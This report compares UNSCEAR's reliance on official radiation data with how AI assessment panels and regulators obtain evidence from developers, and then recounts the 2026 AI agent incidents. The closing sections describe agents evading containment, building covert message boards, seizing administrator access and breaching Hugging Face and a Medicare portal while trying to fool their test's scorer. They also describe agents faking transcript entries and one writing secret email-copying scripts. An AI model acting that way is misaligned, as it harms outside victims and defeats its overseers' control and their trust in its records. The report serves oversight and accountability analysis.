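| Radionuclides in the air abroad | Foreign laboratories and the nuclear-test-ban organization (CTBTO) |

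Only the measurements abroad were fully independent, since the American aircraft flew with Japan's permission.

In 2014 a group of physicians' organizations, including International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, attacked the Committee's first report on the accident for relying on official data, including a release estimate from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state body, and workers' doses taken largely from TEPCO. The agency estimated that about 9 PBq of caesium-137 had been released. Andreas Stohl, at a Norwegian research institute, and his colleagues had estimated 37 PBq, with a range of 20 to 53, using measurements from around the northern hemisphere.

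The gap mattered less than it appears to for people who stayed in their homes, because the Committee calculated their doses mainly from caesium measured in the soil. It mattered more for evacuees, who had breathed in iodine-131 and left before anyone surveyed the ground. Officials measured the thyroids of only 1,080 children in late March 2011, about 0.3 per cent of the children in the prefecture. The iodine soon decayed, so nobody could measure the rest later.

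The critics also had reason to worry about the workers' recorded doses. In 2012 Japanese newspapers reported that a subcontractor's executive had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead, which would have made the recorded doses too low. The Committee had recalculated internal doses for a sample of workers and broadly confirmed the reported values, but it had to rely on measurements made by others, and body monitoring had begun too late to detect the shortest-lived radionuclides.

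For its 2020/2021 report, the Committee used a newer Japanese estimate that about 10 PBq of caesium-137 had been released. Part of the evidence came from ordinary air-pollution monitors, which collect dust on a paper tape. Local authorities had kept the tapes, and scientists later measured the caesium they had collected each hour at about a hundred places. This evidence is unusually good because the people running the monitors were not trying to measure radiation.

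The Committee also used more realistic assumptions about food. Its highest estimate of the average thyroid dose for evacuated one-year-olds fell from about 80 mGy to about 30 mGy. Japanese critics thought this was too low and disputed the assumption that people who eat a lot of seaweed absorb less radioactive iodine. According to the UN Information Service, a team from the Committee visited Japan from 19 to 22 July 2022 to present and discuss the findings.

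The later report addresses the complaint about the size of the release fairly well, since the new estimate fits many more measurements. It addresses the thyroid doses less well because, although the Committee could draw on far more published research by then, much of that research was based on the same few official measurements.

Other critics disputed the health findings. Gao's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* quotes the Australian doctor Helen Caldicott as saying that many people had suffered acute radiation illness. This illness normally begins at around 1,000 mSv. The Committee estimated that evacuees received average first-year doses below 10 mSv, so even a tenfold underestimate would not support her claim.

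### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told colleagues in the Ring of Five, an informal European network, that it had found ruthenium-106 on an air filter. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway soon reported it too, but no government had announced an accident.

The stations pump air through a filter for days and then measure the filter with a gamma detector. A pump that draws 500 cubic metres an hour moves 84,000 cubic metres in a week. If the air contains one millibecquerel per cubic metre, the filter collects 84 Bq, which is easy to measure. The highest reading, in Romania, was about 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, too little to harm anyone there.

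A damaged reactor would also have released caesium and iodine, but the filters held almost nothing except ruthenium. This pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel, where heating can turn ruthenium into a gas and leave most other elements behind. A few laboratories also found traces of ruthenium-103, which gave the age of the fuel. After two years:

- ruthenium-103, with a half-life of 39 days, has fallen to about 1/400,000
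- ruthenium-106, with a half-life of 372 days, has fallen to about 1/4
- the ratio between them has therefore fallen by a factor of about 100,000

The measured ratio suggested fuel about two years out of the reactor, which is unusually fresh for reprocessing.

To find the source, modellers used weather records to calculate how much ruthenium each station would have measured after a release from each possible site. In a simplified example with invented numbers, stations 1 and 2 measure 100 and 25 millibecquerels per cubic metre. A release of 1 TBq from site A would have produced readings of 0.4 and 0.1, so a release of 250 TBq from A explains both measurements. A release of 1 TBq from site B would have produced 0.5 at each station. Site B fits badly because it would need to have released 200 TBq to explain the first measurement but only 50 TBq to explain the second. The real calculations used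 hundreds of readings, including those from stations that detected nothing.

In November 2017 the French institute IRSN estimated a release of 100 to 300 TBq somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Olivier Masson, Olivier Saunier and their colleagues published fuller analyses in 2019. They placed the source in the Southern Urals, most likely at Mayak, and estimated that about 250 TBq was released around 26 September 2017. The Kyshtym explosion, almost exactly sixty years earlier, produced a plume with about 300 times as much activity.

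Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, denied that any of its plants had had an accident and pointed out that the highest reading was in Romania. But levels had risen at several Romanian stations at nearly the same time, as they would when a cloud arrives from far away. In November the Russian weather service published its own measurements, including one from Argayash, near Mayak, that was 986 times the previous month's level. The increase was less serious than the multiple suggests, because the normal level is close to zero, and Russian officials said the concentrations were within permitted limits.

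A Russian commission suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no record that a satellite containing ruthenium had come down. A Russian institute invited foreign experts onto an international commission, which met in 2018 but did not agree on a source.

Strong evidence places the release in the Southern Urals, but only circumstantial evidence links it to a particular operation at Mayak. The plant had an order for a powerful cerium-144 source, which would have required fresh fuel, for a physics experiment in Italy. The organizers cancelled the experiment in early 2018 because Mayak could not deliver the source. Outsiders cannot confirm the link without the plant's logs, and they do not know what failed, how long the release lasted or what doses the workers received. IRSN judged that a release of this size in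 France would have called for protective measures within a few kilometres, but there is no independent record of conditions that close to the release.

In its 2024 summary for the General Assembly, UNSCEAR discussed Chernobyl and Fukushima but did not mention the ruthenium release.

### Which exposures other countries can detect

A government would now find it very hard to hide an open-air nuclear test or a large release of airborne radioactivity. The CTBTO runs about 70 radionuclide stations, and national laboratories have many more. Stations inside the government's own country are less dependable. In August 2019, after an explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea killed several people, four Russian stations in the CTBTO's network stopped sending data for a time.

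| Exposure | What outsiders can measure | What the government or operator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Large airborne release | Radionuclides, approximate place, date and size | Cause, doses near the site |
| Discharge into a river or lake | Little, unless the water crosses a border | Amounts, composition, who used the water |
| Workers' doses | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| Patients' doses | Results that hospitals publish | National totals |
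| Radon in homes | Results that researchers publish | Survey data for most of the country |

At the height of the discharges, the Techa received as much radioactivity every day and a half as the whole ruthenium cloud of 2017 contained, but even today's air filters in Europe would not have caught it. Satellite photographs might now show villages being cleared, and residents with telephones and cheap radiation meters would be harder to silence. But if officials did not respond to a discharge, as in 1949 and 1950, satellite photographs would show little.

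Military plants are still the hardest to assess from outside. UNSCEAR judged public exposure from the legacy of weapons production to be "generally negligible", except after major accidents. That judgement fits the Techa poorly, because much of the river's contamination came from deliberate discharges, and in 2000 the Committee still called some residents' exposure significant. The Committee has few ways to check its judgement for plants whose operators have published less than Mayak's.

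## What evidence AI assessment panels receive from developers and governments

Two international panels assess advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. Like UNSCEAR, neither can make anyone send it evidence. But most of the information they need is held by a few companies, rather than by governments as in UNSCEAR's case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Governments, too, usually have to ask the developer what an unreleased model can do.

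### Who appoints the panels and what they may use

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and backed a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, the host, asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of this *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026.

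More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated the report's advisers, who gave technical feedback. A separate team of over 30 people wrote the text and had full discretion over it. The report lists China, India, Britain and the European Union among the nominators, but not the United States, although most of the leading developers are American. The secretariat comes from both Bengio's research institute in Montreal and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, so the main developers could comment on the assessment of their own products before publication.

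The other panel belongs to the United Nations. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States.

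The UN Panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

Both panels work from existing research. The UN Panel may consult outside experts informally, but its resolution contains no procedure for requesting data from a state or a company. The Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to give the Panel money, and required it to make the contributions public. The Assembly did not ask them for evidence, although it had done so for UNSCEAR in 1955.

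The two panels also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the *International AI Safety Report* and sit on the UN Panel. The UN Panel also cites that report for its account of recent progress. Agreement between the two AI panels is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the American and British fallout networks, which collected separate samples.

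### How the rules compare with UNSCEAR's

| | UNSCEAR | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Scientists appointed by member states to represent them | A chair and independent writers, with advisers nominated by governments | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly in a personal capacity |
| Evidence used | Government data and published research | Existing research | Existing research |
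| Duty on anyone to supply evidence | None | None | None |
| Standing way to ask for data | Questionnaires to national contact persons | None described | None in the resolution |
| Own inspections | None | None | None |
| Outside review of drafts | National delegations | Nominated advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups | Wider consultation planned after the preliminary report |

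The two AI panels face fewer restrictions than UNSCEAR on who writes their reports and what sources they may use. Neither is limited to information from states within the UN system, as UNSCEAR was in 1955, so their members can use university papers, court filings and former employees' published accounts.

UNSCEAR has better arrangements than the AI panels for requesting information. Its secretariat at least knows which states have not returned a questionnaire. The AI panels do not send developers a regular questionnaire, so they have no comparable list of those that have declined to answer.

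The General Assembly also restricted the UN Panel to non-military AI. The Panel has concluded that this excludes chemical and biological risks to the extent that they concern the military domain. Under a rule like this, UNSCEAR could not have assessed weapons fallout or the discharges from Mayak. This boundary will be hard to apply to AI because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and a defence ministry. If the ministry tests the model's ability to break into computer networks, it could treat the results as military even when they apply equally to the civilian product.

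### What the panels report about missing evidence

The UN Panel says it depends on developers for evidence. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and although some disclosures are compulsory, government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel writes that without the kind of standardized independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

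Several developers restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each sets its own thresholds, and no outside party verifies them in a standard way. Researchers can sometimes train a program to detect dishonesty from the numerical activity inside a model, but they can do this independently on a closed model only if the developer gives them access. After release, developers can see how people use their products, but they have no common standard for sharing those patterns without exposing private conversations.

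Bengio and colleagues likewise point out that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. They also found that safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognize a test and exploit loopholes in it. Radiation measurement has no equivalent problem, since strontium-90 decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

The UN Panel's preliminary report ends with a list of seven areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, employment and the AI supply chain. The list does not include developers' unpublished evidence, though the seven areas are only examples and the Panel discusses the problem thirty pages earlier. A minister who read only the chapter on evidence gaps would miss the gap that most resembles UNSCEAR's.

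Some of the Panel's references also show its dependence on what developers disclose. It cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to support its statement about developers restricting their models. To support its point about the lack of outside verification, it cites two pages that Anthropic published in April 2026 about its Claude Mythos Preview model. These are sensible sources, and probably the best available, but they contain only what the companies decided to publish.

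Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN Panel with Bengio, told reporters that the Panel had required broad scientific consensus before including any finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This protects readers from one company's exaggerated claims. It also makes the Panel slow to use a true but alarming result that only one company can produce, because other scientists cannot agree on a result they cannot check.

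### Who can repeat a capability measurement

Outside tests of released models are the easiest to check. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of 2,500 difficult questions on which the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Anyone who pays for access to a model can put the same questions to it. Chance should make little difference:

- standard error at 45 per cent: √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.01
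- expected range: about 2 percentage points either side

A second laboratory that got 30 per cent would therefore have good reason to ask what the first had done differently. But if the model's training data included the answers, both laboratories would get the same inflated score. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the results harder for others to repeat.

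METR, an American non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were nearly too easy for the strongest models. The estimates do not rely on developers' own ratings, but METR needs a developer's permission to test a model before release.

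Government institutes can get deeper access by agreement with developers. In September 2026 The Next Web reported AISI's results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task through their software suppliers without being asked, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are more independent than OpenAI's own tests, but an outside organization can produce or repeat them only if OpenAI gives it an unfiltered copy.

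System cards, the reports developers publish about their own models, cover questions outsiders can rarely test. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic set the threshold, had access to the model without safeguards and made the judgement. An outside biologist can criticize the reasoning in the card but cannot rerun the experiment on the version the public can buy.

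Panels receive the least evidence about what stays inside a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* disclosed that a highly capable research model, which OpenAI used only internally, was the main cause of its agents' break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face could observe the intrusion, but the information about the model's role in OpenAI's research was in OpenAI's records. Some internal events leave nothing for outsiders to observe. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's disclosure in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run them.

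*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses on disclosures by developers. Its references include Anthropic's risk reports from February and April 2026 and the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can estimate training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, if they know roughly how many chips a data centre contains. Take an invented data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If training keeps the chips 40 per cent busy for 90 days, the calculation is:

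- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 4 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

An outsider is unlikely to know the last two inputs. The answer would be 1.6 × 10^26 at 30 per cent for 60 days, and 5.2 × 10^26 at 50 per cent for 120 days. An outsider could tell from this range that the developer is training something very large, but not whether the chips trained one model or six, or what any of them can do. Oak Ridge's scientists were in a similar position in 1979, when they could place the contamination in the Urals but could not calculate anyone's dose.

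Outsiders find it even harder to estimate how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Suppose the raters wrongly credited Claude with 10 per cent of the work that people had led. A true share of 18 per cent would then appear as 26 per cent (18 + 0.1 × 82), but the same error would have produced a reading of at least 10 per cent in February. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the February figure rules out a constant error of that size, and the large increase is probably real by the company's own definition of "leading". Outsiders would need to see samples of the work to judge whether that definition is reasonable,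 or whether the raters had become more generous.

Scientists could measure strontium in the Techa villagers' bones decades after the discharges, but if an AI developer deletes an internal model and its logs, later investigators may have nothing to test. Even a released model can become unavailable when its developer replaces it, unless the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and someone else has kept a copy.

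### Reporting duties in law

Developers now have some legal duties to report, mainly to regulators in Europe and the United States.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
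| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | National market authorities | Usually 15 days at most, less for the gravest incidents | December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours | January 2027 |

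The UN Panel mentions the EU duty for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment or medical devices, but not the duty for general-purpose models, which is more relevant to its questions about frontier AI. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to The National Law Review.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to make a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a slow investigation delays the report.

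The EU has also given its officials powers that UNSCEAR has never had. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. A separate scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs. This is the closest any expert panel on AI comes to compelling evidence, although the Commission decides whether to demand it. Developers' duties apply to models on the EU market, so they are much less suited to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

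California's law requires companies to disclose more about their internal work. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new model.

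The law defines reportable incidents quite narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. If a model broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the intrusion would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, the developer might have to report the same intrusion within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach.

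None of these laws gives an international panel a right to the reports. California exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it has to publish an anonymized summary every year, which the UN Panel will be able to read. EU officials also have to protect confidential information. The new laws let some governments see more, but by December 2026 they had added little that either panel could use.

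An anonymized annual summary may not be much use for science. If it gives a total of twelve incidents, the UN Panel will not know whether they involved one model or twelve, or whether some had already appeared in the EU's figures. UNSCEAR could add up doses from different countries because it knew where each population lived. To combine incident reports, the AI panels would need at least a shared definition of an incident and a code number for each one that different regulators could match.

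### UNSCEAR as a model for AI

The comparison with UNSCEAR influenced the design of the UN Panel. In 2023 the Secretary-General formed the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in their personal capacity. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed an international scientific panel and named UNSCEAR and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as precedents. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) is subtitled "Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy". This balance is difficult because governments are more likely to accept findings that their own representatives have approved, but those representatives may also soften them. UNSCEAR's 2000 account of the weapons plants, which left out Soviet concealment, may be an example of such softening.

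UNSCEAR is the closer of the two precedents for AI, because radiation scientists often needed data from the organization that had caused the exposure, while climate scientists can work largely from public temperature records and satellite data. For AI, the General Assembly chose experts serving in a personal capacity over state representatives, which removes one source of political pressure but does not address access to data.

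Safety practices in other industries offer a different model. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Panel member Qinghua Lu pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards help manage risk. The Panel's first thematic brief also considers nuclear power. According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no single country or organization sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This is a good argument for pooling reports internationally. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel presented these practices as options and made no recommendation.

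*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) contains an earlier and more detailed proposal. Developers would start by voluntarily reporting more about risks and safeguards than the law required. On cybersecurity, they could list their training data, hardware, software components, cloud providers and data centres. They could also report the results of break-in tests and evaluations of what their models can do. A secure institution could pass reports on risks and harms to governments, other developers and independent experts without making them public.

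The most obvious objection to disclosure is that competitors would learn a great deal from a developer's training data and hardware. This is a reason to limit who reads a report, but a weak reason to send nothing, since drug companies routinely give regulators confidential data. As a useful compromise, California's law lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but requires them to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, whereas UNSCEAR had no such notice for the Techa River.

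Security is a better objection, because a full account of how a model broke into a network, or helped with a dangerous biological experiment, could serve as instructions. But a developer could publish success rates, the type of task and the safeguards in place without revealing the method, much as France has released partial data on the clouds from its bomb tests. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's figures, as they must trust France's.

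Sharing more data would not by itself make the panels independent, because the suppliers could gain influence over how the panels interpret it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN Panel's claims to independence need more support. He is mostly concerned that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as necessary, which he thinks favours the companies that sell it, even as the Panel warns about their power. The formal safeguards are better than he acknowledges. Members disclose their interests, and the donors that the Panel thanks are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, none of which is an AI developer. But these safeguards do little to reduce a panel's need to stay on good terms with companies that can stop sending it data.

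The vocabulary of those who supply evidence can also influence an assessment. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the words "misaligned" and "rogue" in accounts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may neglect the managers who designed and approved the test, and so help build the company's defence. The UN Panel's brief on the incident, which drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research, uses "misalignment" in its title. The word is older than the incident and has a technical meaning, so its use does not show that OpenAI influenced the Panel. But the criticism identifies evidence that a technical panel might not think to request, such as who approved the test and what they knew about its risks.

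Prosecutors can demand that kind of evidence. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general, and California's attorney general has served a subpoena. Any documents obtained will go to investigators first and may stay confidential for years. Some could become public if a case goes to court, much as claims for damages helped open the Nevada fallout records.

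## How AI incidents became known in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies that were testing them. An agent is a model that can take a long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. The AI company Hugging Face detected one of these intrusions itself, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The Australian government learned of an earlier one only when OpenAI emailed it.

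| Case | Date of event | First noticed by | Developer knew | Those affected told | Public told | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July, about OpenAI's role | 16 July, the breach; 21 July, OpenAI's role | 5 and 10 |
| Accounts on four other services (OpenAI) | From 9 July | OpenAI | 20–28 July | Under way by 28 July | 28 July | 19 |
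| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | – | By 30 July | – | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency, which reported in July that three Claude models had breached the organizations during misconfigured tests.

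*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post compiled from press reports, says OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. That count uses the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for OpenAI's email. With Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days.

### How two companies found the same intrusion

Over the weekend of 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they found a way around its controls.

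Hugging Face's monitoring software flagged the intrusion within days. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that carried out thousands of actions. The company's staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran an openly published model on their own machines. Their investigation might have taken days instead of hours if every capable model had been under a developer's control.

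Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the breach. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly published model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the intrusion came from a developer's own test. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only Hugging Face's account.

OpenAI found the same intrusion through its own investigation. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity in its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face the next day to get the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline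 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's post "the victim's view" and credits OpenAI with supplying what Hugging Face could not. That account is mostly right, but Hugging Face had more evidence than its post suggests. It told OpenAI on 20 July that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. It is unclear when its staff noticed the name or whether they would have identified OpenAI from it. A server name alone is also weak evidence, because the server's owner might be another victim.

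On 16 July, Hugging Face reported 17,000 actions by the agents. Its later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600. Hugging Face had therefore identified nearly all of these actions before it knew whose agents had carried them out. Some of the evidence came from logs on an outside service that the agents had used.

When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI (2026)). There was an internal alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach three days earlier.

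### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own records contained signs of trouble much earlier. Its technical report gives these dates:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to use the service as a message board.
- **About 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
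- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They took it offline and later rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

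The internal team made its observation 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

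The information was already inside the company but did not reach the people who needed it, so secrecy does not explain this failure. This matters for any panel that relies on asking developers. If a panel had asked OpenAI's security leaders in June whether agents had been communicating without permission, they might have given an honest but wrong answer.

### What the outside investigators received

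OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

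They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, because most of the communication took place on OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates it from 7 to 13 July. METR gives a longer period starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside METR's remit. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but the public account of the warnings in May comes from OpenAI.

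OpenAI's choice of records mattered as much as the dates. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set might be incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

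The investigators could check whether the larger set of transcripts was complete because they also had a copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. UNSCEAR had no comparable list of Soviet sites to check submissions against. But OpenAI supplied METR with both the transcripts and the copy of the board, and the check could not detect agents that had communicated only through other channels.

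Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking entries in about 90 transcripts, or more than 7 per cent of the total. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made METR's copy of the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to a system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

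METR and OpenAI also interpreted the attack differently. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July described agents trying to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Most of them could already produce the required answer but thought the scoring program would reject one obtained improperly. OpenAI's August account includes this reasoning but still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. An outsider without the transcripts could not have judged which explanation was right.

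OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted a removal. METR also admitted that its work relies on good relations with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions.

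On LessWrong, an online forum, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators could not run the model behind 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The reader also criticized the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, because agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that its analysis agents made mistakes and might have misled it. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so without those agents METR would have read far fewer of the records. The criticism of the analysis agents is strongest where METR relied on their summaries, and weaker for the counts of messages and participants, which METR could check in other ways.

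### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it turned to a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files there.

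OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in August, when it searched its earlier training and test records after the Hugging Face incident. Nobody in the Australian government had noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

In Australian dates, the 97 days before the public announcement divide as follows:

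- 19 June to 12 August, 54 days: OpenAI had the record, but its security team had not yet documented the incident.
- 12 August to 10 September, 29 days: OpenAI knew, but the government did not.
- 10 to 24 September, 14 days: the government had OpenAI's email, but the public did not know.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July, OpenAI had published preliminary findings the day after linking its agents to Hugging Face.

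One explanation for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was looking for the culprit, while nobody was looking in Australia. A more innocent explanation is that the Hugging Face breach was more severe and very recent, and OpenAI still had to get stolen credentials replaced. OpenAI found the Medicare case among what it described as billions of past agent runs, and checking a two-month-old incident may well take longer. Neither explanation justifies leaving the owner of a vulnerable website uninformed for a month.

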